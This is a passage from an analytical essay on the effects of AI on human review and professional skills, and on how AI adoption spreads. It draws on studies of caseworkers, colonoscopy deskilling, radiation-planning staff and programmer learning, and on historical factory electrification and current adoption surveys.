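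The caseworkers in Los Angeles did worse by this measure. On the 35 questions with comparable data, they corrected 18.5% of wrong suggestions and rejected 27% of right ones. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 60% of the time. A multiple-choice test is harsher than sign-off, because a caseworker who rejects a wrong suggestion must also pick the right answer from those that remain. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials with similar results, in which doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

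I would be wrong to take this as a general case for dropping review.

AI is well suited to exam questions, and doctors seeing a patient can learn things that the model doesn't know. The AI's error rate may also be well above 2%. In October 2026, the best model scored 77% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help with food stamps, though its questions may be harder than routine claims. At a 23% error rate, the checker in the table would correct 69 errors per 1,000 decisions and add about 8. Human decisions are also a low standard for comparison. According to a figure cited in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), 44% of US food-stamp denials are incorrect.

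Simply counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the checker reviews only refusals, a wrongful override pays somebody who doesn't qualify, while a missed error may leave a family without rent money. An office could reasonably accept several wrongful payments to prevent one wrongful refusal.

A second opinion would make overrides safer. In the example with a 2% error rate, the checker overrules about 16 decisions in 1,000, of which 6 were wrong and 10 were right. Suppose an experienced colleague reviews those 16 files and settles 90% of them correctly. About 16 errors would then remain in the 1,000 decisions, fewer than the 20 without any review, and the colleague would have read only 16 files.

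### Why the results differ

AI error rates are often much higher in experiments than in practice. Half of the recommendations given to one group of physicians in Pakistan were faulty, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong. A caseworker who rarely sees an error, as in the earlier sign-off example, may grow less alert, so these experiments could overstate how many errors she would catch.

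Time also matters, but more of it doesn't guarantee better checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, so the useful measure may be the time available relative to the time a proper check takes.

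Checkers also need to find out when they were wrong. In laboratory studies of risk prediction, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who learned the outcome after each prediction did considerably better than people who didn't. Judges may hear about a defendant who reoffends after release, but they can't find out whether someone they jailed would have reoffended. Similarly, a caseworker may not learn that she wrongly refused a claimant who never appeals. The planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose as a way to pay for vigilance would also supply some of this missing feedback.

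The checker's independent information probably matters most. A radiologist looks at the same image as the AI, whereas a judge can hear things in court that never enter the risk score. Managers may also know things about their staff that an algorithm doesn't take into account. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases that analysts finished on time was 5 percentage points lower than when managers assigned them.

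Extra information can also mislead people, as it did the judges who gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. Still, a caseworker has little chance of improving on the software's decision if she has three minutes and only the file it has already processed. If she can phone the claimant about a missing payslip, she may learn something that wasn't available to the software.

### Effects over months

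Most of these experiments took each participant no more than a few hours, while a caseworker might approve decisions for years. Over that time, she could come to trust the system more, tire of false alarms or learn where it tends to fail. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time.

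They define four effects, which a hypothetical trial can illustrate. Suppose that after a year, caseworkers who have never used AI decide 90% of claims correctly. Caseworkers who get AI for the first time that day decide 95% correctly, compared with 93% for those who have had it all year and 86% for those who had it all year but have just lost access.

- The immediate effect of AI is a gain of 5 points (95 − 90).
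- The habituation effect, from getting used to it, is a loss of 2 points (93 − 95).
- The global effect, which compares a year with AI to a year without it, is a gain of 3 points (93 − 90).
- The skilling effect, which compares unaided work after a year with AI to unaided work without any such exposure, is a loss of 4 points (86 − 90).

A one-day experiment would show only the gain of 5 points. A common alternative is to switch the AI on or off at random for each file, so that every caseworker works both with and without it. But by the end of the year, the people deciding files without AI have been using it on other files, so they no longer represent ordinary unaided caseworkers. If this exposure affected them as much as constant use, the trial would compare 93% with 86% and show a gain of 7 points, more than twice the true global effect.

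The court trial with a null result also showed or withheld the tool's recommendation case by case. Its researchers tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign of it, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping people's access to AI at different times, while some people always have it and others never do. This design separates the four effects, but it takes longer and needs enough decision-makers to fill all the groups. The employer also has to withhold from some staff a tool it may already believe in, and take it away from others who have come to rely on it.

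The limited evidence from longer use doesn't suggest that deference grows steadily. Judges in Virginia relied less on risk scores over time. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use also tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. But these judges and caseworkers could ignore the tool and carry on with their work. A caseworker whose daily quota assumes three minutes per file can't easily do that, and no long randomised trial has followed people in her position.

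Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. While AI is improving quickly, a two-year trial may produce results about a system that nobody uses any more. If AI stopped improving, the system could still be in use when the trial ended, and the office could act on the results.

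## Measured skill loss among professionals and trainees

Colonoscopy is well suited to testing for skill loss because researchers can reliably score doctors on the same task without AI, before and after they get used to having it. Doctors inspect a live image of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and clinics routinely record how often doctors find at least one. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

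### The Polish colonoscopy study

Four Polish clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies in late 2021. They then assigned examinations at random, by date, to be done with or without the AI, so the same doctors worked both ways. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

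Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) mentions a possible explanation: in another experiment, doctors moved their eyes over less of the screen when the AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker might also search less when there isn't one.

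The main objection is that the patients or the working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The later group had more men (45%, up from 38%), but this should have raised the detection rate, because men are more likely to have adenomas. Zhou notes that unrecorded differences could remain, and that it isn't clear how all the later patients came to be examined without AI. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. They may have been more rushed in the second period, when the clinics did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal effects are possible because each period lasted only three months.

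Critics also point out that other measures did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection seems weaker for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% is similar to the drop in the main measure, and a larger study might have found it significant. Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations. If the doctors did lose skill, it may have been mainly in finding less dangerous growths.

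### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

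| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

This trial doesn't refute the Polish result. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' final rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so the trial could have missed a fall of 5 points. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. Perhaps they mostly ignored it, in which case they had little chance to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

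The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI.

In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. It suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, adenoma detection is an incomplete measure of skill, because doctors could find adenomas as often as before while getting worse at finding dangerous growths.

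AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked at the first 1,000 unaided examinations by each of six newly trained doctors. The three trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three trained without it. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to spend slightly longer looking, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to be thorough. The study covered 6,000 patients but only three doctors in each group, so the difference could reflect the individual doctors rather than their training.

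### A year with cancer specialists

Most evidence from other professions is self-reported. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of software practitioners named skill degradation as a challenge. Such surveys measure concern, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities.

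*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had started using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The software drafts a plan that gives the tumour enough radiation while sparing healthy tissue, and specialists review and adjust it. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

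Planning became 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. But a specialist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists, who design the plans, said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand. A couple of them made a plan from scratch at the researchers' request, but it took them longer than it used to. One doubted that the team could cope if the system went down for a week.

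This is weak evidence about the size of any loss, because the exercise was informal and the study had no systematic skill test or comparison group. It is better evidence of how a loss could go unnoticed, since every figure the administrators watched was improving. When staff proposed setting aside time for manual practice, one administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

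A few people found their own ways to practise. One person made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another person's team held a weekly bet on what the software would recommend, with a free coffee for the closest guess. The bet takes little time and makes people form a judgement before they see the answer. A benefits office could do the same with a few files a day. Ehsan and colleagues didn't test whether these habits preserved skill.

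### Learning a new skill with AI

Trainees face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

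The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

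Screen recordings showed six ways of using it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
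| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as the average person without AI, and took a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. However, the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able, so telling everyone to ask for explanations might not produce the same scores.

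In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to study a topic with ChatGPT or with traditional methods, and gave a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for the other group. However, the reported statistics imply that only about 85 students took the test. If different kinds of students dropped out of the two groups, this could account for part of the gap.

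*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at a US college. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 points higher on a test straight afterwards and 5.1 points higher a week later, when nobody had AI. As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the results depended on how people used AI. Students who mainly had it explain things kept their test gains, while those who had it write for them produced better essays only while they had access to it.

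The different results may also depend on what people do with the time AI saves. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, so their total learning time hardly changed. At work, an employer is more likely to fill the time with extra cases. A trainee caseworker who finishes a file early will probably get another one rather than time to read about housing law.

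The design of the tool can also limit the harm to learning. The Hechinger Report describes a 2024 school experiment in which students who practised with ordinary ChatGPT scored 17% worse on a later test than students who practised alone. A version that gave hints without revealing the answer neither lowered nor raised test scores.

### Calculators, surgeons and pilots

People had similar fears about earlier technologies, and the best-studied case, the calculator, is reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators generally improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. For a comparison with AI, though, it matters how the calculators were used. In the 1986 analysis, by Hembree and Dessart, students used them alongside ordinary lessons and generally benefited, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed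 to hinder basic skills. In the 2003 analysis, by Ellington, the clear gains came when students could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, results were mixed but showed no sign of harm.

Schools kept teaching and testing arithmetic after calculators arrived, so the calculator studies support giving people a machine while still making them learn the task. They are much weaker evidence about what happens in an office that stops training people because the machine does the work. Calculators also left students to decide what to calculate, whereas current AI can take over the whole problem.

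Other comparisons are mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies in which older adults who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, but this may be because healthier people use more technology. They also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

Sometimes losing a skill does little harm because people stop needing it. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, technology had advanced enough for them to handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, but the outcome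 depended on further technical progress. If AI stopped improving, nobody could count on better AI to fix the problems that today's AI leaves to people.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well after years of using automation. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising a failure. Similarly, caseworkers in a benefits office might still fill in every form correctly while getting worse at noticing when a claim makes no sense.

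Aviation regulators responded by requiring or encouraging practice. US airline pilots already had to make three take-offs and landings every 90 days to keep flying passengers. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Since 2019, simulator training has had to include manually flown departures and arrivals, and manual flight with unreliable airspeed readings. These exercises make pilots diagnose a problem as well as handle the controls. Few other professions have such rules. Airlines can follow them without losing business, because their competitors have to follow them too.

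### Fewer future experts

A profession can also lose skill without any individual losing it, if too few juniors replace the experts who retire. Some evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer juniors. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed US payroll records and found that, after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners but doesn't prove it. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and beginners are often the first to suffer in a downturn.

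Juniors who do find work may learn less from their seniors. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, developers in 12 of 13 accounts said they had stopped asking senior colleagues practical questions, such as how to implement something, because AI answered them. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design. Most said that learning with AI was quicker but shallower. Getting fewer practical questions leaves seniors free for harder ones, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

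Fewer students are entering the field as well. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%, while undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly. Press reports attribute the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but enrolment figures alone don't show how much of it is due to either. Graduate programmes, for example, rely heavily on foreign students, whose enrolment also depends on visa rules. The field had also been growing unusually fast, so some decline might have come anyway.

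AI's role in weakening skills is much better established in short experiments than in whole professions. Shen and Tamkin assigned participants at random, so AI probably caused the lower quiz scores, but their experiment covered only an hour of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned.

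If people recognised that AI had plateaued, students would probably return to computer science, as they did after the dot-com crash. The number of new majors at US research universities halved between 2000 and 2007, then recovered and eventually passed its old peak. But such a recovery takes years, and a student who enrols in its first year may need another decade to become a senior engineer.

Junior jobs might not come back easily if AI stops improving. AI would still do routine work cheaply, and an employer that trained a beginner would still risk losing them to a competitor. Students have little reason to enrol if nobody will hire them afterwards. However, employers would have a stronger reason to train people once experienced staff became scarce and expensive.

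### How fast lost skill returns

Very little direct evidence shows whether professionals regain lost skills after they stop using AI. The Norwegian trial comes closest. On average, its examinations after AI took place about four months later than those with AI for experienced doctors, and about six months later for inexperienced ones. If these doctors had lost skill while using AI, they had largely regained it by then. But Pedersen and colleagues didn't test anyone without AI during the AI phase, so there may have been no loss to recover. A better trial would test doctors without AI on the day they lost access and every month afterwards.

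The US aviation regulator's judgement is that a short lapse is easy to repair. An airline pilot who misses the 90-day requirement can requalify with three supervised take-offs and landings. This rule applies to people who already know how to fly, and it mostly concerns the hand skills that Casner and colleagues found to be durable. Recovery was much slower in Caosun and Aral's example, but they assumed that speed rather than measuring it.

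Recovery might also be slower after ten years of reliance on AI than after a few months, but nobody has followed professionals for that long. People who never learned the skill would have to start from the beginning. The trainees in Orzeszko and colleagues' study each had to perform at least 500 supervised colonoscopies before working alone, which is possible only while skilled doctors remain to supervise them.

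## How long a technology keeps spreading after it matures

The harm from lost skills and careless checking depends partly on how many institutions use AI, and that number could keep growing for decades after AI stopped improving. American manufacturers began using electric motors in the 1880s, but thirty years later most of their machinery still ran on other kinds of power.

### Electric motors in American factories

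A factory of the 1880s typically had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts connected each machine to a shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity replaced this system. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. From the 1890s, some used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. Eventually, owners gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

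Replacing steam engines with electric motors saved little money, because energy usually accounted for between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of making a product. The bigger benefit came from rearranging the machines. Machines driven by shafts had to stand in rows, but once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange them in the order of the work. Manufacturers often reported 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, equipment and workers.

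To get this benefit, an owner had to redesign the factory or build a new one. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow progress before the 1920s largely to old plants that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity also became much cheaper after 1914–1917, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new factories. After growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

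The power supply kept improving, so this wasn't a pure plateau. But much of the delay came after the best arrangement was known. A few manufacturers were already giving each machine its own motor before 1900, and by 1904 most observers expected this to become standard for nearly all large tools. Yet some engineers still defended the older group system in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine used motors to turn its long shafts until 1962.

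A benefits office that shows an AI recommendation beside each file is at a similar stage to the factories that kept their shafts. It could later redesign its forms, staffing and appeals around automated decisions without any better AI. This redesign would be harder to reverse than buying the software. Factories with individual motors no longer needed walls strong enough to support the shafts, so their owners couldn't easily go back to steam.

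Manufacturers also came to depend more on outside suppliers for electricity. Figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* imply that purchased electricity drove 36% of factory motor capacity in 1909 and 64% in 1929. The motor capacity that ran on factories' own electricity also grew, so factories came to depend more on utilities without generally losing their fallback capacity. An office can lose its fallback capacity more easily, because that capacity consists of caseworkers, who retire.

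### Four stages from invention to diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton University, expect AI to follow a similar path. The essay *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four stages in their "AI as Normal Technology":

1. Invention produces new methods, such as better ways to train AI models.
2. Innovation turns those methods into products that people can use.
3. Adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use the products.
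4. Diffusion consists of the changes in procedures, organisational structures, laws and norms that support this use.

Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* describes four stages, including invention, innovation and adoption. Large language models are an example of invention, an AI code editor is an example of innovation, and individuals using AI to create simple apps are an example of adoption. A capability plateau would stop the invention of better models, but the other three stages could continue.

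Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stages to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Developers can't anticipate every situation in which people will use a complex model, so a system that does well in testing may fail in practice. One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

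People in organisations also know many things that nobody has written down. A new caseworker may learn from a colleague that one landlord's letters always give the wrong date, but a software developer would have no record of this. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also points to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation, which discourage doctors from handing decisions to AI. Some institutions are hard to change even when the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

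### Does slow spread keep people in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people have a good chance of staying in control if AI spreads gradually. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so institutions have "many points of leverage" between a new capability and its effects. A hospital can refuse to buy a tool, an insurer can refuse to cover it, and a regulator can restrict it after the first accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They also expect market forces to drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using.

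A plateau would give institutions at least as much time to use this leverage. But market forces are a weaker safeguard when companies, like the claims contractors, don't pay for most of their errors. *Lab vs. Life* also raises the worry that careless companies or countries might outcompete careful ones, and concludes that keeping people supervising closely is a choice.

Time also helps only if somebody uses it, and people may never see a reason to act when change comes in small steps. Suppose a benefits office cuts the share of decisions that a person reads carefully by 20% each year, because of a budget cut one year, a good audit in another, and the retirement of two experienced caseworkers in another. A minister who would intervene only after a 30% cut in a single year would never intervene. After ten years, the share of decisions read carefully would be about 11% of what it was at the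 start.

Each step could be sensible given the one before. By the time a manager considers the last cut, few people remember how the office used to work, and most of the remaining staff may never have decided a claim alone. Institutions' slowness is also a problem, because a ministry that takes fifteen years to adopt AI may take just as long to change its rules on appeals.

One remedy is to compare each year with a fixed starting point, so that the minister sees the 89% cut. Slow spread also helps, because offices that adopt AI late could show what careful human review achieves, just as steam-powered factories operated alongside electric ones for decades. Staff in those offices could also help retrain others. But these benefits shrink as the last offices adopt the technology, which is when a country would most need people who can still do the work.

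### How many organisations use AI

The newest official figures suggest that AI still has a long way to spread in the US. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms were using AI in the survey period ending 3 May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail.

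The survey asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about use in any business function. That change makes the long-term trend look steeper than it was. Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and was around 9% by mid-2025 (Federal Reserve note, 2026). Under the new wording, it was about 18% at the end of 2025.

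In the European Union, 20.0% of businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the European Data Portal. The figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and cover enterprises with at least ten employees (BTA, *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*). The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

Surveys of people give higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms. Part of the gap exists because large firms use AI more and employ many people. Another Census paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), finds that the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Some employees presumably also use AI without their managers knowing.

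| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | Mid-2025 | About 9% |
| US firms using AI in any business function | May 2026 | 19.8% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| EU firms with at least ten employees using AI | 2025 | 20.0% |
| US individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |

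Governments also publish inventories of their AI uses. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. A tool that transcribes meetings for five people may count as one entry, and so may a tool that helps decide millions of payments, so a doubling of entries is weak evidence of how much the government relies on AI.

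None of these figures measures delegation. The most common use of AI among EU firms in 2025 was analysing written language, which 11.8% of them did, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. That could mean sorting customer complaints or deciding which ones to reject. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about a survey in which most US doctors said they used AI. Many uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, and they could still make the decision themselves.

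The benefits office would answer "yes" to the Census question when it first used AI for advice, after it moved to three-minute sign-off, and after it stopped reading most decisions. Official adoption rates could therefore level off while delegation continued to grow. They could also rise for years without much delegation, if most new users only wanted help with their emails. Records of how much people let AI agents do on their own would be more informative.

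### Competition and other reasons to adopt

Organisations sometimes adopt a technology for one reason and keep it for another. Devine quotes an engineer whose company sold electric equipment by promising factories savings of 20% to 60% on coal. The customers discovered other savings that mattered more. A benefits office might similarly buy AI to draft letters and realise only later that the AI also lets it reduce its staff.

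Competition sometimes makes firms adopt technology faster. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen studied European firms after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The EU then removed import quotas on some Chinese products, which let them compare firms that suddenly faced more competition with firms that didn't. The exposed firms increased their use of computers, and jobs shifted towards more technologically advanced firms. Chinese competition accounted for about 14% of the technological upgrading in the countries they studied between 2000 and 2007. Competition from other sources may have added to this, but much of the upgrading could have had other motives.

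Competition may have a different effect on how thoroughly firms adopt a technology. In *The Process of Innovation Assimilation by Firms in Different Countries* (2006), Zhu, Kraemer and Xu surveyed 1,857 firms in ten countries about doing business online. Firms under more competitive pressure were more likely to start, but less likely to make it a routine part of their work. Zhu and colleagues suggest that competition drives firms to chase the latest technology before they have learned to use what they already have. If so, a plateau in AI might lead to deeper adoption, because there would be no better model to wait for. A manager could spend two years reorganising an office around a system without worrying that the system would soon be obsolete.

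Both studies concern older technologies, and neither measured whether firms stopped checking the results. They support the view that competition spreads technology, but the claim that competition also makes firms drop human review rests mainly on models such as the two-firm game.

Competition can also increase the use of AI without producing much benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is happening in legal services and scientific research, where productivity gains lead to an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage, but the judge has ten times as much to read. The court might then want AI to summarise the documents, even if nobody there had planned to use it.

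### Falling prices

Lower prices could also spread AI during a plateau. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) compared the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks at different times. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. By their estimates, this was four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell in the century up to 1973.

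One of the benchmarks is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question, 750 times less. This is an extreme case, since a 13-fold annual fall would have cut the cost only about 45-fold over the same period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year.

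These estimates hold performance fixed, so they approximate how prices might behave at a plateau. Better chips, more efficient software and competition between suppliers could continue to reduce costs. But past price cuts happened while AI was also improving, and some of the same research probably contributed to both. Epoch AI also warns that the fall might slow, because very small models may never be capable enough for general work. Cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their ability. An office that switched to a cheaper model with the same benchmark score might therefore get worse decisions.

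A price cut matters most to organisations that can't yet afford AI or want to use it on a much larger scale, and less to those whose main expense is reorganising the work. Price is probably not what keeps most very small firms from using AI. The Census Bureau found no significant increase in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, even though AI was rapidly getting cheaper.

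Cheaper AI also makes human review look more expensive by comparison. Suppose AI drafts a benefits decision for 30 cents and a caseworker spends three minutes checking it, at $40 an hour. The check costs $2, so the reviewed decision costs $2.30. If the AI's price falls to one cent, a reviewed decision costs $2.01 and an unreviewed one costs one cent. Dropping review still saves $2 per decision, but a contractor that drops it could now charge a tiny fraction of the price of a rival that keeps it.

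### What could slow adoption

Disappointment could stop some organisations from expanding their use of AI. Fortune (2025) describes AI projects that stall because companies add AI to existing workflows and leave it unclear who is responsible for the results. While AI is improving, a disappointed manager can hope that the next version will fix the problem. If AI stopped improving, she would have to redesign the work around the system's known faults or abandon the system. Some managers would abandon it, especially where the faults are as serious as those of the sepsis tool.

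Liability might slow the delegation of decisions to AI more than it slows the use of AI. If courts held hospitals responsible for every error in an automated diagnosis, hospitals could still use AI to write up notes and suggest diagnoses, but they would have good reason to keep a doctor in charge. They might instead keep a doctor mainly to take the blame, which would protect the hospital without making the diagnosis safer.

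Organisations also have to fund reorganisation from the same budget as everything else they need. Electrification sped up when investment was plentiful, so a fall in investment could delay the equivalent changes for AI. Investment might fall if investors lost faith in AI because it had stopped improving. Suppliers might then raise prices to cover their costs, and some would go out of business. Their customers would have to find another system or go back to human work, and going back would be much easier for an office that had used AI for one year than for fifteen.

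## Usage logs and the authority users give to AI

Unlike adoption surveys, AI companies' logs record what people delegate to AI, how long the system works alone and how often somebody stops it. The most detailed logs come from coding agents, AI systems that can read files, write code and run commands on a programmer's computer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. After each instruction, Claude Code works until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median run lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest runs grew quickly. Over about three months, from autumn 2025 to early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

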